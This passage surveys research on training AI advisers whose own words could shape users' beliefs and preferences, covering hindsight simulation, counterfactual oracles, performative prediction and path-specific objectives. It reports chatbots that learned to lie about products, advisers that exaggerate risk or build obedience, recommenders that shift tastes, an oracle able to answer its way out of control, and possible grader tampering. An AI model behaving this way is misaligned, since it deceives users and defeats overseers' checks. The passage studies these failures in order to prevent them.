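Personal advice raises a more basic problem, which is deciding what counts as a good outcome. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews evidence that people report following a chatbot's advice on careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, and that flattering advice can change how they feel about their relationships. Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to leave their partner. It is easy to record whether the couple are still together a year later, but that doesn't show whether the advice was good. The user's happiness is more relevant,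 but the usual way to measure it is to ask the user, and the chatbot has helped form their view of the relationship. For career advice, salary and job security are measurable, but how much they should count depends on the person's values.

A designer can still use independent measures for parts of this advice, such as whether a chatbot was right about the qualifications a job requires. For the choice as a whole, the only available outcome measure is often another rating, given later.

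### Letting people judge with hindsight

A later rating can still be much better than an immediate one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots to advise simulated customers, each with a requirement such as an 8K television. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

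Training a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the customers' actual score to −0.71. The model had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), another language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees this simulation before rating the conversation. Chatbots trained this way achieved an actual score of 0.18.

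Liang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service twice.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same for a chatbot that misled its customers as for one that helped them. Hindsight works here because it replaces the customer's prediction, which the chatbot can distort, with an outcome that the chatbot can't influence. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect it. The Llama 2 chatbot still reached a score of 0.12 when the researchers used its own small model to simulate the outcomes.

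Even in this simple setting, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they could not discover in hindsight that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Long-term consequences are also difficult to capture. Liang and colleagues prove that as the period of hindsight grows, ratings approach those of someone who has seen every consequence, but the period may have to be long. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is at most 10. Up to 3.1 of that can come after the tenth step, and less than 0.05 after the fiftieth. If each step is a year, waiting fifty years for a rating is impractical, and a simulation of those years would be largely guesswork.

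The proof also assumes that the customer's preferences are fixed, so it covers advice that misleads people about what will happen but not advice that changes what they want. In the three-fund example, savers who received the persuasive message loved fund C. If they loved it because they expected to get rich, a disappointing pension would lower their ratings, but if the message had given them a taste for risk, they might not regret their choice even with the same pension.

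Real conversations contain both patterns. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted or coached. Of those who regretted it, some wrote "it wasn't me" and others said they should have trusted their own intuition. These users still had their own standards, so seeing the result was enough to change their judgement of the advice. The users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied. Asking them later would help only if something had changed their minds, and an adviser that is still talking to them can explain away whatever goes wrong.

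### Good results by manipulative means

Even a perfect outcome measure does not limit how the adviser achieves the outcome. Suppose a drug benefits any patient whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, but a cautious doctor prescribes it only when the software reports a risk above 30%. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the software reports that accurately, the doctor won't prescribe the drug. The patient would do better if the software reported 35%, so an adviser trained purely on patients' health would learn to exaggerate the risk.

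An adviser optimised for the decisions people make with its advice could also learn to make them more obedient. Chen and colleagues prove that the best result an adviser can achieve never gets worse as people become more likely to follow its advice. Their adviser cannot affect this likelihood, but a real one might, by earning trust or by undermining people's confidence in their own judgement. The outcome measure would count only the resulting decisions, and not a patient's needless fear or a doctor's loss of skill, unless the designers had included them.

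As a safeguard, Noti and Chen suggest training the risk algorithm only for accuracy and leaving a separate program to decide when to show its estimates. Training then doesn't reward the algorithm for distorting an estimate to influence someone. This rules out the inflated 35%, but the separate program could still mislead people by choosing which accurate estimates they see. If it were trained on outcomes, it might show a hesitant doctor every high estimate and hide the low ones.

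Another safeguard is to tell people how the adviser chooses its messages and check that the advice still works. "Don't hire" was misleading if it meant that most type-E applicants were bad. But McLaughlin and Spiess showed participants which recommendation the algorithm gave for each personality type and reminded them that it had no information about the role. The benefits were larger among participants who correctly answered all the questions about how their algorithm worked, which suggests that the advice did not depend on misleading them. The exaggerated risk score would fail this test, because a doctor who knew that the software had added 15 points would subtract them.

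## Predicting what would happen if the advice were never read

An adviser that gains from how people react to its forecasts has a reason to distort them, as with the software that exaggerates a patient's risk. Designers can remove this gain by scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. The operators of their counterfactual oracle either read an answer or score it, but never both.

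Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a more dangerous system than a fund adviser. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from their control. They arrange the oracle's rewards so that it gains nothing from people's reactions, rather than trying to find and block that answer.

### Hiding answers at random

The oracle first answers a question about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. A random draw then decides whether to erase the answer, which means hiding it from everyone. In the rare cases when the answer is erased, an automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was. If the answer is not erased, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before they read the answer.

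Let F be the true figure and o the oracle's answer. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so its average is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If a company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8, answering 6 always scores −4, while answering 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

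The oracle can receive a reward only when its answer is erased, so it does best by reporting the expected value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. If F is a person's choice, this is the unaided-choice target, a forecast of D(∅).

Most of this is ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that an erased case is a training example picked at random. Developers usually label some data, train a system and deploy it. Because the data then become outdated, Paul Christiano suggests in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that they also label a random subset of cases after deployment. If the system can't predict which cases will be labelled, it can't treat them differently from the rest. Erasure adds the condition that nobody who could affect the true figure sees the answer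 first.

### Why making an answer come true earns nothing

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin diagram, which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, the read world, but not in the other, the unread world. The important arrows are:

answer → read world

answer → reward ← unread world

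This diagram has no path from the answer through the world to the reward, unlike the diagram for a system whose scored predictions people read. Of the two worlds, the answer affects only the read world, which has no effect on the reward. By the path criterion, the oracle therefore has no instrumental control incentive on either world. A false prediction of bankruptcy might still ruin a healthy company in the read world, but the prediction is scored against the unread world, where the company survives and the prediction is wrong.

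Nobody can run the world both with and without the advice being read, so the method uses a random draw instead of a second copy of the world. As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out, the oracle then never has the incentive and the ability to change the world at the same time. Published answers still influence people, but the oracle's training doesn't account for how.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

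Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the predictions, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changes the profit, because investors and customers respond to it:

profit after publication = 0.7 × unpublished profit + 0.6 × prediction

The network learned only from erased cases, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in cases where its prediction was published. If a company would make a profit of 6 without a published prediction, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Further training would not correct this error, because the oracle gets no feedback from published cases.

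A prediction p that is still correct after publication must satisfy p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. This gives 0.4p = 4.2, so p = 10.5. If the oracle published 10.5, it would be right, but only because people had believed it. Someone who wants to know how the company would do without the publicity needs the answer 6, while an investor about to buy shares along with the forecast's other readers needs to know the profit after publication.

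### Stable and optimal predictions

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that jams the fastest road by recommending it to everyone leaving a concert. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital software. A warning that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge may defeat itself by prompting follow-up care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will die may fulfil itself by leading doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

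Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for performative predictions. A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the world that results from publishing it. It is optimal if no other prediction, once published, would have a lower average error in the world it produced. In general, neither property implies the other.

Developers can arrive at a stable prediction without intending to influence anyone. Suppose they publish 6, observe a profit of 7.8, retrain the system on this result and publish 7.8 the next time. If the company's unpublished profit stays at 6, the results develop like this:

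| Round | Published prediction | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 |
| Limit | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Optimal predictions are harder to find, because developers need to know how the world would respond to every prediction they might publish. In the company example, 10.5 is optimal as well as stable, since its error is zero. An invented variation separates the two. Suppose that high expectations attract speculators, so that profits vary randomly around the average given by the formula, with a variance of 0.8 times the prediction. The average squared error is then

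(4.2 − 0.4p)² + 0.8p.

The stable prediction, 10.5, has an error of 8.4. The optimal prediction is 8, with an error of 7.4, even though the average profit after publishing it is 9. A system trained to minimise this error would publish a forecast that is too low, because lower expectations make the company's profit easier to predict. For the same reason, an adviser scored on how well it predicts the choices of people who have read its forecasts could raise its score by steering them towards predictable choices.

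### When several answers would come true

Some questions have more than one self-fulfilling answer. Suppose an oracle names which of the 26 companies will be the most profitable and publishes the profit that company would have earned without a published prediction, but says nothing about the others. If it names the company that would have earned 20, that company's profit rises to 26, while the best of the others earns 25. The oracle could therefore name any of the top six companies and be right about which is the most profitable.

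*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, they lose interest and 0.1 becomes correct, whereas if it announces 0.9, money and effort arrive and 0.9 becomes correct. An announcement of 0.8 is also self-consistent but unstable, because a slightly higher or lower expectation would move the outcome towards 0.9 or 0.1.

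Rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which answer the oracle should give. An answer of 0.1, which probably ruins the startup, and an answer of 0.9, which probably saves it, both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so they score equally on accuracy. The choice between them would then depend on some accident of training or, in a more capable system, on a hidden preference. Erasure avoids the problem because the startup has only one probability of success if nobody reads an answer.

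### What people do when an answer disappears

The oracle's forecasts depend on what people do after an erasure, and people may seek advice elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then learn to predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that routinely doing this makes the answers harder to interpret and use.

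Suppose the company in the example has two oracles, and whenever one's answer is erased, people read the other's. Each oracle then learns to predict the profit that results from publishing the other's prediction. Training leads to predictions p and q that satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6q and q = 4.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is 10.5 for both. Each oracle learns only from its own erased answers, yet together they reach the self-fulfilling prediction that erasure was supposed to prevent. A comment on Dai's post points out that organisations could cause this by accident if they run separate oracles with separate random draws. They could prevent it by using one shared draw that erases either all the answers or none.

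A chatbot company can't withhold its competitors' advice, so some users whose answers are erased will ask another chatbot. The company's erased cases then measure what people choose without its chatbot but with every other source available. This is a reasonable baseline for judging what one product adds, but not for learning what people would choose using only their own judgement.

Rare erasures also provide little training data. If an adviser hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield only about 100 examples. Hiding answers more often would help it learn faster, but more users would go without answers, which could be dangerous if the answers include medical warnings. Holtman proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world. The system works out which answer would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, then shows them that answer. No user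 loses an answer, but the system never observes how real people respond to a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they would learn as little about the current question from that answer as from a blank screen.

People may also react to not receiving advice. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, withholding some advice changed how people treated the advice they did receive. Investors who are used to a daily forecast might likewise take a missing one as bad news. The oracle would then correctly predict how alarmed investors behave, but that prediction would be a poor guide to how they would behave if the forecast had never existed. Erasures should therefore be unannounced where possible, and nothing else should depend on the draw. If answers disappear mainly during power cuts, for example, the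 oracle learns to forecast what happens during them.

Erasing today's message doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Noti and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's risk estimate on every case changed how they made their own estimates, even before seeing the algorithm's estimate for a case. Erasing a message therefore shows what an experienced user does without that message, not what they would have done if they had never used the adviser.

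An adviser could still use the answers people read this month to make their unaided choices more predictable next month, when some of its answers will be erased and scored. Training that rewards each answer only for its own accuracy gives it no reason to do so. But as noted in the discussion under Dai's post, population-based training can reward performance across separate questions, and this method led Krueger and colleagues' programs to exploit their effects on the future. Dai also warns that training might produce a system that pursues some goal other than accuracy on the current question. Erasure protects the true figure from the oracle's influence, but the researcher Alex Turner objects in the same discussion that a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the automatic grader, which is itself a physical machine.

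### A forecast for a world the reader is not in

Heitzig's more basic objection is that the forecast assumes nobody will read it, which is false once the founder does. If her success depends on what she and her investors believe, reading the forecast could change her chances, and the forecast doesn't account for that.

How much this matters depends on how the reader will use the forecast. A hospital deciding which patients need follow-up care wants to know who would return without it, so a forecast that assumes no one reads it is the right one. Holtman similarly notes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks hope its warnings will keep its predictions from coming true. But a founder deciding whether to leave her job needs to know how the startup will do once her investors have read the forecast, which a counterfactual oracle doesn't predict.

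### Answering with a range

Heitzig therefore accepts that the answer will influence people, which is usually why they ask for it, and tries to stop the oracle from choosing among self-consistent answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a fixed rule determines the set.

It is too weak to require only that the probability of success after the oracle announces a set lie within that set. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets it, but announcing that range would be useless.

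Heitzig's stronger rule accounts for readers who may narrow the answer down. An optimistic investor who reads "0.1 or 0.9" may act as if the answer were 0.9. The set must therefore contain every probability that could result from readers acting on any part of it, and no others. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle reports it.

The calculation starts a set with the probability of success if the oracle refuses to answer. It then adds the probability of success if the oracle announces that number, and repeats this step for every combination of the numbers found so far until no new ones appear. In some cases it only approaches the complete set in the limit.

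The answer is simple if the designer allows only unbroken ranges and two conditions hold. First, the outcome must change continuously with the announced probability and never fall as that probability rises. Second, announcing a range must not lead to an outcome beyond those that its individual values would produce. The reported range then runs from the no-answer probability to the stable answer that repeated announcements would reach from there. Heitzig sets the startup's no-answer probability at 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lower the probability to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it again, and so on down to 0.1, so under the two conditions the oracle would report "between 0.1 and 0.4". For the company that would earn 6, the same method gives a range of 6 to 10.5.

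Heitzig's full example violates the second condition, because vague answers unsettle the founder and pull the outcome towards 0.4. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. A more inclusive rule, which requires the set to contain every self-consistent probability, gives 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller set leaves out 0.9, the possibility the founder might most like to know about, but she would learn very little from the larger one. Designers have to choose a rule in advance, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

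Both rules require the oracle to predict how people would respond to many reports it never makes. It can correct its predictions only from the outcome that follows the report it does make. Heitzig's proposal also starts from the no-answer probability, so it still depends on a counterfactual forecast.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI. Its trained Predictor estimates probabilities, while the choice of what to release is still made, but by separate code called the Scaffold. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its initial assumptions and the data.

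The training has to be consequence-invariant, which roughly means that it must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens when people see its answers. The developers can't even choose between two saved versions by comparing how accurate their published predictions were. They may record those outcomes, but only as ordinary observations for a later training run.

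The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because it treats publication as an intervention. In the company example, it could estimate a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a prediction and 7.8 if someone publishes 6. A counterfactual oracle gives only the estimate of 6. The Scaffold can then search for a prediction q that the Predictor would still endorse after its release. In simplified notation, the condition is

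q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y in situation x. There may be one such prediction, several or none. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If there are none, it can choose the answer that comes closest to satisfying the condition. It withholds an answer altogether if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

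Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what consequence-invariance rules out. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published prediction, as long as the prediction is between one quarter and three quarters. Every prediction in that range is correct, so a system could drive the number towards 10 by predicting mostly rightward steps below 10 and mostly leftward steps above it, without hurting its accuracy score. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image futures alike. If it pushes the number to the right at 3, it must push it equally hard to the left at −3, so it can't drive the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still drive the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

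The protection therefore depends on which futures the Predictor's initial assumptions treat as equivalent. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They assume that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar errors, and their safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They set out requirements for a system but have not built one.

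An auditable rule makes the choice visible, but the choice still isn't neutral because it depends on which harm the rule specifies. The Scaffold would announce 0.9 if the harm is the startup's failure, but it might announce 0.1 if the harm is investors losing their savings, because fewer people would then invest. Heitzig suggests the set-valued rule to remove discretion from this step, but notes that the Scaffold is designed to release a single answer.

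### From a forecast to advice

An adviser trained only on erased cases can learn to forecast what each investor would buy without advice. It can use this forecast to decide when to speak. McLaughlin and Spiess showed that a recommendation helps only if the person would otherwise have made the wrong decision, so a fund adviser could stay silent when it expects the investor to choose well and explain the fees when it doesn't. The company can also use the forecast to check the adviser's effects. If far more people buy the worse fund after talking to a chatbot than were forecast to buy it without advice, the company has strong evidence that the chatbot is doing harm.

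But repeating the forecast to the user is not good advice. It would name the worse fund for more than a third of the investors in the fund experiment, and at best it would leave everyone's choice unchanged.

Showing people the forecast could also make their choices worse, because people tend to treat a forecast from an adviser as a recommendation. In the three-fund example, the forecast would name the second-best fund, B. Without seeing it, 40% of savers would buy A. If half of them switch to B after seeing the forecast, the share buying B rises to 80%, and the average independent value of all savers' choices falls from 7.6 to 6.8. The adviser's score stays the same, because it comes entirely from savers who never saw the forecast. Erasure therefore removes the reward for deliberately misleading people, but it also prevents training from correcting an adviser that misleads them by accident.

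Designers can get more useful answers by asking what would result from each option instead of which one the user would choose. In the fund experiment, both funds track the same index, so an automatic grader could calculate what each would have paid, whichever one the investor bought. An oracle scored on its forecasts of both payouts after erasures would have no incentive to make either fund look better than it is, and the investor could compare the two forecasts.

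Predicting what would happen if the advice were never read is harder when only the chosen option produces a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased unread. If doctors choose which patients receive it, they may pick the healthier ones, and the oracle would learn how well those patients do instead of how much the treatment helps. Assigning the treatment at random in some erased cases would solve this problem, where that is ethical.

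Even with perfect forecasts of results, the adviser would still have to weigh return against risk in a choice like the one between the aggressive and conservative pension portfolios. It could use the saver's own risk tolerance, but its earlier messages may already have changed that tolerance.

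## Scoring advice by the preferences the user would have had

If an AI adviser may have changed a saver's tolerance for risk, its designers can estimate what that tolerance would have been without the adviser and use that estimate to score the advice. Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into a general training method, the path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen variable, such as the user's preferences.

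### Which parts of the world are delicate

Designers using this method first decide which parts of the world are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call a part delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm deliberately).

A person's political views fit both descriptions. There is no agreed ranking of political views, and it might be unethical to write one into a recommender system. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers don't trust themselves to describe it, or the law forbids acting on it, as with deliberate attempts to move a share's market price. The delicate part can also be the mechanism that gives the system its reward. A penalty for tampering with that mechanism may not work, because the altered mechanism might no longer apply the penalty.

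### A model in which the message cannot change the user

Let Z be the delicate part of the world, here the user's preferences. As before, Z(m) is the value Z takes after message m, and Z(∅) is its value after silence. An ordinary objective picks the message that maximises

E[U(m, Z(m))],

while a path-specific objective picks the message that maximises

E[U(m, Z(∅))].

The second formula gives the utility of sending m to a user whose preferences developed as if the adviser had stayed silent. No such user exists, so the designers calculate the score in a modified causal model. They delete the arrows from the adviser's messages to the user's later preferences. They also delete the arrows that connect the two indirectly, since an adviser could otherwise change a saver's tastes by first changing the saver's bank balance. They keep the arrows out of the preferences, so preferences still affect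 what users choose. With no path from the message through Z to the utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The system then carries out in the real world the action that scored best in the modified one. Holtman builds several other safety mechanisms the same way, including an emergency stop button.

In the earlier savings example, persuading a saver to enjoy frequent trading earned 17 points over four months, while sensible advice earned 16. If the designers treat the saver's taste for trading as delicate, that taste never changes in the modified model. Persuasion still earns 2 points in the first month, but each later month earns at most 4 because the taste stays the same. The total is at most 14, so sensible advice scores higher.

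### Ice cream and a person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path to it. The agent can take a long path, try the short one or push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
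|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, task ends | reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. In that calculation, barging gains nothing and the short path remains blocked, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1. The low reward is intended, because by assumption the reward leaves out something that matters. If that were a penalty of 11 for barging, which the designers couldn't specify, the same behavior would score −1 for the ordinary agent and still 1 for the path-specific agent.

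The path-specific agent doesn't try to keep the person where they are. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, which sometimes barged by accident and then went for the cold ice cream. It averaged 1.43 on the original reward and 0.9 with the penalty for barging included.

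An adviser trained this way would likewise respond to new preferences, including those it had caused by accident. If its careless remark led a saver to enjoy trading, it would then give advice suited to someone who enjoys trading. In the ice-cream example such accidents are rare and random, but an adviser's accidental effects might all push preferences in the same direction.

### Filling in the missing preferences

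To calculate the score, designers need values for preferences that nobody will observe. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get them.

| Method | What replaces the user's actual preferences | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | the preferences that would develop under a trusted policy, such as silence | designers can simulate both the user and the system |
| Baseline rule | the preferences predicted by a rule for how they usually change | designers know how such preferences normally develop |
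| Frozen state | the preferences recorded at some earlier point | designers can record them and expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the baseline policy the most principled option and the other two rougher substitutes. Everitt and colleagues propose an example of a frozen state, a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Whichever method designers use, the replacement must not depend on the adviser's message, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. A company would break this rule if it used data from people already using its adviser to estimate how tastes "normally" develop.

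Designers who freeze preferences also have to decide how often to record them. Suppose each month's advice raises a saver's tolerance for risk by 2% as a side effect. If the adviser records the tolerance again every month, the recorded value will about double in three years, even though no message was rewarded for raising it. Recording it only once prevents this, but then the adviser also ignores any change the saver makes for good reasons.

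### Slower drift in a simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not readers' loyalty to the service, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by making good recommendations. They changed the score that population-based training uses to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it as if the recommendations had not affected readers' interests.

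The baseline policy made random recommendations, and the simulation modelled how readers' interests would develop under it. The baseline rule made each reader's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step. The frozen version used readers' initial interests.

Over 100 runs, all three methods slowed the change in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The baseline policy did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, which is what the researchers wanted. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, context swapping, seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more.

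Interests still drifted under all three methods, and even when the recommendations were random. The simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw, so any recommender changed them. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive therefore removed only the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on readers. To reduce the rest, the designers would have had to penalise the drift itself or accept less accurate recommendations.

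### Learning preferences from interaction histories

Real users' preferences are harder to infer, because a company sees only what people click on. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using records of past recommendations and choices to learn a model of how preferences change, then testing a new recommender on that model before releasing it.

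A neural network is trained to predict a user's next choice from the lists of items the user has seen and the choices the user has made. The network must first estimate the user's current preferences, which a fixed formula then converts into the probability of choosing each item on the next list. In this formula, people are more likely to choose items they value more, but sometimes choose others. If the formula is right, a network that predicts choices well must also have learned something about preferences.

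To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a list, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. Many such simulations show how the recommender would change a group of users.

The next problem is deciding which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues pick two courses of development that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them, rather than trying to define harmful changes. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they change "naturally", which ideally means the way they would change if the user could see and consider all the available content without a recommender choosing any of it. Nobody has data on such users, so the researchers approximate them with people who receive random recommendations.

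The penalised recommender is trained to maximise the sum of three equally weighted scores. Each measures how much users value the items they chose, but the first uses their current preferences, the second uses the preferences they had at the start, and the third uses those they would have had with random recommendations. The recommender can still raise the first score by changing the user's preferences, but this tends to lower the other two, because the items that please the changed user would not have pleased the original one.

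Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up. The users gradually adopted preferences that the available recommendations could satisfy more easily, and some preferences made their choices more predictable than others did. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users to those preferences. The table compares recommenders trained directly on these users. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximised the immediate score, and "long-horizon" ones maximised the total score over time.

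| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences furthest. It concentrated those preferences in one small region, and by the end users were choosing items that they would originally have valued at slightly below zero. The short-sighted recommender had a similar but weaker effect. The penalised long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe courses.

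This recommender unsurprisingly has the highest sum, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The more informative result is that its engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, and also lower than that of the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

A real company couldn't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the test using only what the network had learned from 7,500 recorded sessions of ten choices each. A penalised recommender trained on the network's simulated users scored 15.52 in total with the "real" ones, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way. The network ranked the two correctly, so a company relying on it would have chosen the better recommender, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17,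 more than twice the true figure.

The method depends on the formula that links preferences to choices. When the researchers deliberately gave the network a wrong formula, it still estimated preferences fairly well but predicted choices less accurately, which gave some warning of the error. However, the simulated users were simpler than real people, whose tastes also depend on what they believe about the world.

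Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, because they too changed the simulated users, in roughly the opposite direction from the other recommenders. The penalty would also apply to a recommender that introduced someone to good music they would never have found by chance, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Random recommendations have no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, since giving random answers is very different from staying silent.

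### When knowledge and preferences change together

To score a message by uninfluenced preferences, a designer has to change the user's preferences in the model while leaving everything else as it would be after the message. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified a problem with this step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the problem affects their own method.

The problem can arise in a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. An AI system chooses each new player's first opponent. If a skilled opponent uses a flashy, expensive weapon to beat the player, the player concludes that the weapon is the key to winning and buys it. The designers want to stop the system from exploiting this, so they score each match by the purchases they predict the player would make if the player's original ranking of the weapons had not changed.

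The fix works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain sword and one with a flashy sword. The player learns to use a sword either way, and only the ranking differs. The system has data on players who know about swords and consider both equally good. Those players buy the cheaper sword, so the flashy opponent has no advantage.

In a variation of this example, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as effective as the plain sword but works differently. Players who lose to the mace come to overrate it, but they also learn how to use one. The data contain players who know about swords and rank the weapons equally, and players who know about maces and rank the mace higher. The score requires a prediction for players who know about maces and rank the weapons equally, but the data contain no such players. The table uses invented prices of 2 for the sword and 10 for the mace.

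| | Opponent with sword | Opponent with mace |
|---|---|---|
| What the player learns to use | sword | mace |
| Player's new ranking | equal | mace is better |
| What the player spends | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted spending with the original ranking, if rankings drive purchases | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted spending with the original ranking, if knowledge drives purchases | 2 | 10 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. If the system learns that rankings drive purchases, it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the mace over another. If it learns that knowledge drives them, the player's knowledge serves as a proxy for the ranking, so the system will keep choosing that opponent and players will keep overrating the mace, as they would if the designers had done nothing.

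More data may help only a little. Among millions of players, a few will learn to use the mace without overrating it, but they may be unusual in other ways, such as buying it because they like how it looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on the behaviour of a few unrepresentative players.

Financial advice can also change both knowledge and preferences. A conversation about a risky fund teaches a saver how the fund works and may also make risk more appealing. If the two always change together, records of such conversations can't show what the saver would buy if only their knowledge had changed. The company could try to separate the two changes by experiment, for example by explaining the fund to some savers in deliberately dull language. In general, though, experiments cannot identify these effects once they extend over several steps.

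### Side effects and stability

One reply to the mace example is that removing an incentive was not meant to remove all influence. Everitt and colleagues' definition of instrumental control incentives excludes side effects. On this view, the system no longer gains from changing the player's ranking, and any remaining change is a side effect.

The reply defends the definition but does little to help the players. A system that has learned the wrong explanation of their purchases chooses the same opponents as one that is trying to deceive them.

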